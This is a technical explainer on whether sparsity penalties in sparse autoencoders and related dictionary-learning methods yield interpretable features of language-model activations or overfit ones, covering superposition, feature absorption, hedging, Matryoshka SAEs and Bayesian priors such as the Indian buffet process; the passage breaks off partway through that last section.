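# Whether sparsity pressure on learned features yields interpretable units or overfit ones

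## Features, dictionaries and two ways to count features

Sparse dictionary learning methods represent each item in a dataset as a sum of a few parts, and learn the set of available parts from the data. The items may be photographs, sounds or, in much recent work, the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers use a penalty or similar device to limit how many parts are used at once, expecting this to produce meaningful parts that recur in other items. But a learned part may fit only one item, or result from the penalty or the random initialization, and still look coherent when inspected.

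### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. The vector's length, d, is the number of dimensions of the layer, which is 768 in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In layers where every number passes through its own nonlinear function, researchers call the numbers neurons, and the obvious way to interpret a network is to find out what each neuron responds to.

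A neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, in which case it is called "polysemantic". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

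The leading explanation starts from features, which are properties of the input that the network represents as directions in activation space, whether or not any method has found them. An activation vector is then a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore hold more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions seem slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active together, so interference matters less as features get rarer. One of their toy networks had to fit five features into two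 dimensions. When all five were common, training kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the smallest case, where two features, each present independently with probability p, are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. Decoding by sign fails only when both are present, since h is then zero, so it recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. A linear decoder never recovers more than half, however rare the features are. The wrong kind of method can therefore miss a feature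 that is in the network.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions sit at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions do not overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by feature directions rather than by neurons. There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". Limiting the word to properties that people understand would exclude anything a network has discovered that people have not. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Treating each feature as a single direction is also a simplification. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes toy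 networks that arrange their inputs on circles and lattices, though *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that sparse coding can still find local structure in such cases.

### The dictionary equation

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions, one can try to work backwards from the vectors to the directions. The equation is

x ≈ Dz + b

where x is an activation vector of length d, and D is a table of numbers with d rows and m columns. Each column is a learned direction, usually of length one, and the columns together form the dictionary. The vector z has m entries, nearly all of them zero, which give the strength of each direction on this input, and b is a fixed offset that is the same for every input. A column together with the rule that sets its entry in z is a latent. The distinction between latents and features matters throughout: a feature belongs to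 the network, a latent to the dictionary that somebody has fitted to it.

Usually m is much larger than d, so that even with D known there are more unknowns in z than equations to fix them, and infinitely many z would fit. Sparsity is what makes the problem solvable at all. Finding the sparsest exact answer is computationally intractable in general, and the usual remedy is a small neural network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), that learns to guess z in one step. Its encoder computes

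z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where W has m rows and d columns, c is a list of m offsets that act as thresholds, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder is the dictionary equation itself, x̂ = Dz + b. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to bring x̂ close to x while a penalty keeps most of z at zero. Bricken and colleagues chose so weak an encoder partly on purpose. A stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself has no means of reading, whereas an SAE has roughly the powers of one of the network's own layers.

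Three numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Width, m, is the total number of latents. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average vector. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a public SAE for one layer of GPT-2 with a width of 25,000, an L0 of 65 and an explained variance of 93%, so about one latent in 385 is active at a time. None of the three numbers measures whether the latents are meaningful. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking reconstruction on activations held out of training, and adds that a low training loss does not imply interpretability.

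The method predates its use on language models. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, fitted a sparse code to photographs of natural scenes and obtained small, oriented, edge-like patterns, similar to those that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied codes with more elements than input dimensions. Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionaries to the layers of a language model in 2021, and Sharkey and colleagues then showed on generated data that an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty (a sparse autoencoder, or SAE) could find the features that had produced the data. In September 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied SAEs to the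 small Pythia language models. In October Bricken and colleagues applied them to a one-layer model, splitting its 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had fitted SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

### Two counts

"Sparse" can refer to either of two quantities. One is the number of latents active on a single input, and L0 is the average of this number across inputs. The other is the number of latents used anywhere in the data. This second count cannot exceed the SAE's width but may be far below it, because many latents can permanently stop activating during training. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Sparse coding traditionally minimises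 only the number of neurons active on each input and leaves the total free (Braun, 2020, *Sparse coding*). SAE penalties do the same, while certain Bayesian priors favour a smaller total.

A dictionary can do better than another on one count and worse on the other. Suppose that every input is a coloured shape, with one of 100 colours and one of 100 shapes, so that there are 10,000 possible inputs, and that the activation vector for a purple star is the purple direction plus the star direction. (*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses a smaller version of this example, borrowed from a 1989 paper by Thorpe.) A dictionary of parts has 200 latents, one per colour and one per shape, and two are active on each input. A dictionary of whole items has 10,000 latents, one per combination, and one is active on each input. Both rebuild every activation vector perfectly, but the dictionary of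 whole items has half as many latents active per input and 50 times as many in use.

If the training data contains no purple stars, the parts dictionary can still describe them, because it has learned purple from other purple things and star from other stars. The item dictionary has no latent for them, so it can at best blend neighbouring items. For instance, it might combine a purple circle and a red star at half strength each, which wrongly includes half a circle and some red. This difference does not show up in reconstruction error on the training data.

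Adding a latent for a combination of features can lower L0 even with only two features. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider features A and B, which sometimes occur together. With one latent for each, L0 is p(A) + p(B). If a third latent represents "A and B", and the first two are inactive whenever it is active, L0 drops to p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) with the same reconstruction. The combined latent lowers L0 whenever the two features ever occur together, even if purely by chance. In the limit, preferring low L0 leads to a dictionary with one latent per data point. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct perfectly and be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

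A wide autoencoder without a sparsity penalty can copy its input, which is useless for interpretation but works just as well on inputs outside its training data. Memorising whole training items is a different failure, and pressure to reduce L0 makes it more likely. This is hard to reconcile with a common defence of the penalty, given by Shu and colleagues, that an SAE without it could simply memorise its training data.

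One response is to penalize both counts at once. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the dictionary as a code for sending activation vectors, and bound the code length of one input by L0 × (B + log₂ m) bits, where each active latent takes B bits for its strength and log₂ m bits to identify it. A wider dictionary therefore needs more bits to identify each latent. For the GPT-2 dictionary above, with B = 7, the bound is 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for sending the raw activations. For a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, they report 13,993 bits, but that figure seems to multiply the two terms in the bracket. Adding them, as the formula does, gives about 2,006, so the ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but by much less. The SAE also has some advantage in this comparison because its reconstruction is imperfect, while the other two are exact. The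 same principle gave a sensible result on handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal test error, those with very low L0 had latents resembling whole digits from the data set, those with high L0 had small fragments, and the one with the shortest description had pen strokes that many digits share. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the same measure to an image model, where identifying the active units takes more bits than any other part of the description.

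The bound is little help for the coloured shapes, though. With latents that are simply on or off, B is zero, and the parts take 2 × log₂ 200, about 15.3 bits per input, against log₂ 10,000, about 13.3, for the items. A code that exploits the fact that every input has exactly one colour and one shape needs the same 13.3 bits for the parts. The parts dictionary's advantage is that it is fifty times smaller to send, but Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary's size because it does not grow with the amount of data. Description length per input therefore does not reliably favour parts, even when it accounts for dictionary width.

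Sometimes a combination of features should have its own unit. Olah notes that a code with one unit per combination can represent a red circle beside a blue square, whereas separate units for red, blue, circle and square would respond identically to that scene and to a red square beside a blue circle. In the two-feature case, if A and B are strongly correlated, a latent for the pair shortens the description.

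### Where memorisation happens, and four properties of a latent

Whether an item latent is an error depends on the network. If the network itself has memorised, with a separate direction for each coloured shape in its training data, an item dictionary describes it accurately. Or the network may add colour to shape, as in the example, while the dictionary fitted to it afterwards stores whole items. The latents look alike in both cases, but new combinations help to separate them. If the network's activation vector for an unseen purple star is still the sum of purple and star, the network is combining features and the memorisation is in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues were concerned with the second case when they reported that standard dictionary learning methods overfit significantly. They also worried that latents might reflect structure in the text that is irrelevant to how the network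 uses it, so they checked how each latent they studied affected the network's output, which is not used to train the SAE.

Even simple probing can mislead about which features a network has. If a network has one unit for each combination of colour and shape, a linear probe (a classifier trained on the activations) will easily detect "red" by adding up the units for red shapes. Olah thinks such a network should not count as having a red feature.

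Claims about latents therefore need to distinguish four terms. A latent is *recovered* if it matches a true feature of the network in its direction, in the inputs on which it is active, or in both. Checking this directly requires knowing the true features, which is possible in toy data but rarely elsewhere. A latent is *memorised* if it represents particular training items and does not help with new ones; the opposite is a reusable latent, which helps describe many inputs, including unseen ones. A latent is *reproducible* if it reappears when training is repeated from another random seed. Bricken and colleagues ran a harder version of this test, changing the network as well as the dictionary, and found a counterpart to their Arabic script latent whose activity correlated with the original at 0.91. A latent is *interpretable* if a short description predicts when it will be active. Cunningham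 and colleagues scored GPT-4's descriptions this way, and the scores for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57.

In the item dictionary, two words perfectly describe the latent for a green triangle, and training runs under the same penalty may well keep producing it. Yet it is no help with any green shape or any triangle outside the training set, and if the network adds colour to shape, the latent matches none of the network's features. A latent can also match a feature without being interpretable. Elhage and colleagues imagine a protein-folding network that has learned some chemical structure unknown to people. A latent that matched this structure exactly would be recovered, and perhaps reusable and reproducible, but nobody could say what it meant.

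## Penalties on how many features are active at once

The simplest way to keep few latents active would be to add a fixed penalty for each active one, known as an L0 penalty. But training adjusts an SAE's parameters according to how small changes in them affect the loss, and slightly weakening an active latent doesn't change the number of active latents. Early SAEs for language models therefore penalised the total strength of the active latents, which changes smoothly, while later designs control the number directly. All of these methods favour descriptions with fewer active latents, and such a description sometimes needs latents that match none of the network's features.

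### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Researchers call the smooth substitute the L1 penalty. The loss for one activation vector is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the bracket adds up the strengths of all the latents, none of which is negative. The number λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for weaker and fewer activations.

The penalty also has a Bayesian reading. Suppose that x equals Dz + b plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and that before seeing x we expect each latent's strength to follow a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|zᵢ|/s) and so peaks sharply at zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability of z given x is then proportional to

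exp(−‖x − Dz − b‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|) / s).

The most probable z minimises the negative logarithm of this product. Multiplying that negative logarithm by 2σ² gives the squared error plus (2σ²/s) times the sum of strengths, which is the L1 loss with λ = 2σ²/s. The penalty should therefore be heavier when the data are noisier or typical activations are weaker.

The Laplace prior only loosely fits the idea of sparse features. It is continuous, so a vector drawn from it has no entries that are exactly zero. Zeros appear only because we take the single most probable latent vector. The prior also treats the latents as independent, but many properties of text depend on each other. For example, any token that is the word "short" also starts with S.

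Even when a latent has the right direction and is active on the right input, the L1 penalty makes its activation too weak. If a feature has true strength a and a single latent represents it with strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. Its derivative, −2(a − z) + λ, is zero at z = a − λ/2 (if a is below λ/2, the best z is zero). With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best z is 0.8, where the loss is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, compared with 0.40 at the correct value of 1. This error is called shrinkage. The penalty subtracts the same 0.2 from every active latent, so weak activations lose the largest fraction of their strength. For example, an activation with a true strength of 0.3 drops to 0.1.

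Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage by comparing the length of reconstructions with the length an unbiased SAE would give them. Ordinary SAEs produced reconstructions that were too short, and the shortfall grew with λ. Scaling the activations back up afterwards does not fully correct this, because the penalty can also distort the directions. Their Gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to select which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. This removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. In a mostly blinded comparison, raters found the latents of the two designs about equally interpretable.

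The L1 penalty also has a loophole. An SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every dictionary column, which halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one, or by multiplying each activation by the length of its column before adding up the penalty.

### Choosing the active latents directly

The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues drops the L1 penalty, which shrinks activations. For each input, it keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises reconstruction error alone. This fixes L0 in advance, so there is no λ to tune. But every input gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term.

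BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so a complicated input can have more than k and a simple one fewer. Whether a latent is active then depends on the other inputs in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, set to the average of the smallest activation kept in each batch. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports better reconstruction than TopK at every k tested.

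*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which uses thresholds from the start. An encoder output is usually high when the feature is present, and low but not always negative when it is absent. ReLU lets the small positive values through, so the latent can activate when the feature is absent. Lowering the latent's offset would remove these false positives, but it would also subtract the same amount from every correct activation, which is again shrinkage. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets everything below it to zero, and passes everything above it unchanged.

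This penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its strength. Unlike L1, it doesn't shrink the feature in the example above. Keeping the feature at its full strength of 1 adds 0.4 to the loss, while dropping it adds 1, so the loss is lowest when the feature is kept at full strength. Dropping a feature gives a lower loss only when its strength is below √0.4, about 0.63.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds using the average loss over many inputs, which changes smoothly with the threshold even though the loss on one input does not. Raising a threshold slightly silences only the activations just above it. Silencing each one lowers the sparsity penalty by λ and usually adds some reconstruction error. Training estimates the net effect from inputs whose encoder outputs fall in a narrow window around the threshold, then moves the threshold in the direction that reduces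 the loss. On Gemma 2 9B, the resulting JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same L0. Both designs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and in the JumpReLU SAEs these very frequent latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

The three methods are similar, differing mainly in how they set the penalty for an active latent. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the priors that TopK and BatchTopK imply. In these, TopK in effect sets a separate penalty for each input, at whatever level leaves k latents active, and BatchTopK sets one penalty for the whole batch. With JumpReLU, researchers choose a single penalty, λ, beforehand, and the number of active latents follows from it. The priors for TopK and BatchTopK also treat each input's code as an independent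 draw, although neighbouring tokens in a text are related. The choice of k or λ matters because, according to work that Shi and colleagues review, too low an L0 makes latents mix correlated features.

### Why latents die

A latent that is inactive on an input contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training on the ordinary loss does not adjust it for that input. If it is inactive on every input, it stays inactive. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity.

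One cause of dead latents is that activation vectors often share a large common component. A latent's encoder output is the sum of its response to the average activation vector and its response to how the current input differs from that average. If the average is very large, the first response outweighs the second, and TopK always selects the latents whose random starting directions happen to align with the average, regardless of the text. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the share of dead latents then approaches 1 − k/n for a dictionary of n latents, or 99.2% when k is 64 and n is 8,192. Subtracting the average first removes this cause.

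The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, e = x − x̂. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) writes this loss as ‖e − ê‖², where ê is the decoder's output using only the dead latents with the largest encoder outputs. With a weight of 1/32 on this term, Gao and colleagues found almost no dead latents at the end of training. The remedy works less well when L0 is very low. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, more latents died in BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 15, despite the auxiliary loss. These latents activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. The auxiliary loss also does nothing to make revived latents meaningful, since it rewards them for fitting whatever the other latents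 missed.

### Feature splitting

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described feature splitting, in which several more specific latents replace a single one as a dictionary gets wider. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters in base64 strings and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled them until they found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

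Sparsity pressure helps explain why the general latent disappears. Suppose that every base64 token has a general base64 component and exactly one of three specific components. An SAE with room for only one latent does best by learning roughly the general direction. With more room, it could keep the general latent and add three specific ones, which would reconstruct every token with two active latents. But three latents that each combine the general direction with one specific direction reconstruct every token just as well with only one active latent. The general direction then has no latent of its own and is only a component shared by three dictionary columns.

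Much of the extra capacity in a wide dictionary goes to refinements of this kind. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when an SAE doubles in width, only a third of the larger one's latents represent anything new. The rest represent much the same concepts as the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

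Splitting is not in itself an error. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B in which one latent responded to words starting with a capital L and another to words starting with a small l. They regard this as a change in the level of detail. Both latents are easy to identify, and which level is more useful depends on the purpose. When a probe predicting "starts with L" could use two latents instead of one, its F1 (a score out of 1 that reflects both false alarms and missed cases) rose by about 0.08, and each latent after that added less than 0.01. Combining the two latents therefore recovers the general concept for anyone who wants it.

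Bussmann and colleagues object that the network may use the general concept. A later part of the network may use "punctuation mark" as a single feature, which a dictionary with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks does not contain. The objection is fair if the dictionary is treated as a list of the network's features, but less so if it is used to describe the text. The base64 example also shows that a finer latent can pick out a real distinction nobody had thought to look for.

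### Feature absorption

The same pressure can leave a general latent in place but stop it from firing on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, two features might be perpendicular unit vectors, S for "starts with S" and T for the word "short". The activation vector for most words beginning with S contains S, and the one for "short" is S + T.

An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs "short" with two active latents, each of strength 1, so L1 is 2. The second latent can instead point along S + T. Its column must have length one, so its direction is (S + T)/√2 and its strength on "short" is √2. The reconstruction is still exact, but only one latent is active and L1 falls to about 1.41. The first latent must then be inactive on "short" but active on other S words. An encoder row equal to S − T does this, since it gives 1 for an ordinary S word and 0 for "short".

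Both solutions use two latents, so a penalty on the total number of latents would be the same for both. The description length from the previous section would be lower for the solution with the gap, because it has fewer active latents to identify per input.

Chanin and colleagues called this "feature absorption" and proved that L1 favours it whenever one feature occurs only together with another. Their proof gives the merged latent an L1 penalty of 1 rather than 1.41, because it does not require the columns to have length one. The conclusion still holds with that requirement. If the second latent points along T + δS, and the first latent's strength on "short" falls to 1 − δ to compensate, then the L1 penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which decreases as δ rises from 0 to 1.

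They also trained SAEs on generated data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the general feature's latent did not activate when both were present, and the specific feature's latent represented the general feature's direction as well. Fifty dimensions easily fit four features, so superposition cannot explain this result. The pattern also appeared in a weaker form when the hierarchy was imperfect. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still activated when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, showed absorption too. When the budget of active latents is fixed, merging two features into one latent leaves room for another latent to activate,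 which improves the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE, with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It activated on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe on the activations classified it correctly. A separate latent for "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, where 1 means the same direction. The main latent's similarity was about five times as high, but the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly the same amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Once they had removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching it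 off had no significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the S component that the "short" latent had absorbed.

"A is for Absorption" measured how common absorption is by counting the words for which the probe was right, every first-letter latent was silent, and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, several hundred in all, including some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more frequent in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where the general latent is only weakened or where several latents share the absorption. It also covers only first letters, which are one narrow family of features, and it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information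 to another token.

In the toy case, absorption leaves the general latent with the right direction but the wrong pattern of activity, while the specific latent is active on the right inputs but has the wrong direction. The general latent may also seem interpretable, because the examples on which it is most active all fit the description. The gaps show up only if someone searches for inputs where it should have been active but was not. Researchers can reconstruct a split feature by adding up a few obvious parts, but the exceptions to an absorbed feature look arbitrary and nobody has a list of them. Such exceptions would be a serious weakness in a latent meant to detect deception, for example.

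### Feature hedging

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes a different error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, each latent tends to pick up parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own.

The smallest example has a single latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. On 30% of inputs the general feature occurs alone, and on 10% it occurs together with a more specific one. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, it misses the specific feature every time, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the specific feature adds a small error when the general feature occurs alone, but reduces the error by more when both occur. The average falls to 0.07, although the latent now matches neither feature. Chanin and colleagues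 plotted the loss for the same probabilities and found the minimum between the two directions, with or without an L1 penalty.

So the reconstruction error causes hedging, and the sparsity penalty can reduce it. In one experiment, the second feature occurred on 20% of inputs that contained the first and on 10% of the others. A latent that mixes the two features then activates slightly more often than one that represents only the first, so a strong enough L1 penalty restored the correct direction. The penalty did not help in two other cases. If the second feature occurs only with the first, mixing adds no activations. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent takes on a negative amount of the second, which also adds no activations.

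The true features are unknown for real SAEs, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then gave it and an unextended copy the same extra training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents now represent, the extra training should remove those parts from the old latents' directions. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with the copy, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. In one SAE, a new latent for style-sheet links in web pages took the largest component from an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links.

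Across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell as width grew but never reached zero, and it was far worse at widths of 4,096 and below. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because they lack the L1 penalty that helped in the toy case. The measure assumes that absorption changes only the general latent's encoder, not its direction. This is true in the toy models, but nobody can check it directly in a language model.

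Hedging therefore gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, while absorption gets worse as it gets wider, so no width is obviously safe. Even very wide SAEs for language models seem to miss some features, so a real SAE probably shows hedging for some features and absorption for others.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The main remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann and colleagues. It orders its latents and is trained on the sum of the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries. In their largest experiment, the dictionaries contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and all 65,536. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the input without the latents that come after it, which pushes the early latents towards general features.

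In the example above, suppose that the latent for S is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for "short" comes later. If the S latent is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of S + T and has a squared error of 2. If the S latent is active, the error is 1. Leaving it inactive, which meant one fewer active latent in an ordinary SAE, now reduces accuracy. And once the S latent is active on "short", there is no reason for the later latent's direction to include S.

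Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, both with an L0 of 40. With the Matryoshka design, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the average number of latents for each first letter fell from three to one. Scores for written descriptions of the latents were about the same. Explained variance dropped from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. Shi and colleagues report that in a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents worsened absorption in every design except Matryoshka. They also describe a 2026 audit that advises against two other scores on which Matryoshka SAEs had done well, but that did not test the absorption measure. The evidence is strongest for first letters and weaker for the broader claim that the latents are better separated.

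Nesting also brings hedging back. The smallest dictionary inside a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE with no latent for "short", so tilting its latent for S towards "short" lowers the error, as with the single latent in the hedging example. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs also had more dead latents than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was low. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that ordering features from general to specific does not guarantee that another training run would find the same general features.

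Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the two errors cancel. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so they gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave an almost perfect result. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on probing and splitting, and still scored well on absorption. But the right weight depends on how often the features occur together, and in some toy cases no single weight corrected every latent.

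## Bayesian priors on how many features exist

The penalties in the previous section act on one input at a time, and researchers choose the dictionary's width by hand. A Bayesian model can instead treat the number of latents as unknown. Its prior gives a probability to every possible set of latents, of any size, and Bayes' rule combines this with how well each set explains the data. Latents that the data do not support should then drop out. This approach has worked well in small tests with known features, but several proofs show that the number of remaining latents is not a reliable count of the features that exist.

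### Automatic relevance determination

Automatic relevance determination (ARD), which David MacKay developed in the 1990s, starts with more latents than the data should need. It gives each latent's dictionary column a zero-mean Gaussian prior with its own variance v. If v falls to zero, the whole column becomes zero and the latent is off for every input.

ARD sets the prior variance v to the value that maximizes the evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. Suppose a latent has a single weight, which the data alone would put at w with error variance s². Under the prior, w varies around zero with variance v + s², so the evidence is highest at v = w² − s², or at v = 0 if w² is below s². If s = 1, a latent with w = 0.8 is off. With w = 3, v is 8 and the final estimate of the weight is 3 × 8/9, about 2.7. With w = 10, the estimate is 9.9.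 ARD therefore hardly shrinks strong weights, whereas L1 subtracts the same amount from all of them. But even if the true weight is zero, noise puts w more than s from zero about 32% of the time, and the latent survives with a small weight.

*Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes maximising the evidence as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. With a broad Gaussian prior and plenty of data, the log evidence is roughly the best log-likelihood the model can reach minus a penalty of (L/2) ln N, where L is the number of parameters and N the number of inputs. With a million inputs, adding a latent with a column of 768 numbers increases this penalty by about 5,300 units of log-likelihood, or 0.005 per input. The increase is the same however often the latent is active. An SAE's sparsity penalty instead applies on every input where the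 latent is active, and does not penalise latents for merely being available.

### Spike-and-slab priors

ARD determines whether a latent exists at all. To determine whether it is active on a given input, a model needs a prior that gives exactly zero a positive probability, which the Laplace prior behind L1 does not. A spike-and-slab prior does this by mixing a spike at zero with a broad slab of other values. *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling* (Zhang, 2022) describes a version in which a latent's strength is zero with probability 1 − π and otherwise comes from a Gaussian distribution.

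Bayes' rule then gives a probability that the latent is active. Suppose π is 5%, the slab has variance 9, and we observe the strength with noise of variance 1. An observed strength of y multiplies the odds of "active" by

√(1/10) × exp(0.45y²).

The square root reflects the slab's breadth, since a prior that spreads its probability over many strengths gives less to each one. An observed strength of 1 gives a 2.5% probability that the latent is active, a strength of 3 gives 49%, and a strength of 4 gives 96%. An SAE instead treats the latent as active above a threshold and gives no measure of uncertainty near it.

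This still leaves two numbers to choose, the probability π and the total number of latents. The Indian buffet process (IBP) gives each latent its own π, which can be updated from the data, and removes the limit on the total.

### The Indian buffet process

Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, build the prior as the limit of a finite model. Let Z be a table with N rows, one per input, and K columns, one per feature. The entry zᵢₖ is 1 if input i has feature k and 0 otherwise. The finite model is

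πₖ ~ Beta(α/K, 1)

zᵢₖ ~ Bernoulli(πₖ).

Each of the K available features gets its own probability πₖ, drawn from a beta distribution, and each input has the feature with that probability, independently of the other inputs. When K is large, the beta distribution puts most of its weight near zero, so most features are rare. Its mean is α/(K + α), which makes the expected number of features per input αK/(K + α). With α = 5, this is 4.76 for K = 100 and 4.998 for K = 10,000, so making more features available hardly changes the expected number per input.

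The next step is to average over the unknown πₖ. If m of the first n − 1 inputs have feature k, the probability that input n has it too is

(m + α/K) / (n + α/K).

As K grows without limit, α/K vanishes and this probability becomes m/n for any feature already in use. Each unused feature has a probability close to zero, but there are nearly K of them, so the number of new features follows a Poisson distribution with mean α/n.

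Griffiths and Ghahramani describe the result as customers (inputs) passing along a buffet with infinitely many dishes (features). The first customer takes a Poisson(α) number of dishes. Customer n takes each previously tried dish with probability m/n, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a Poisson(α/n) number of new dishes. In their example with α = 10, the first customer took 17 dishes, and the second took seven of those and three new ones. The probability of a pattern of shared features does not depend on the order of the inputs, so every input has a Poisson(α) number of features, as the first does.

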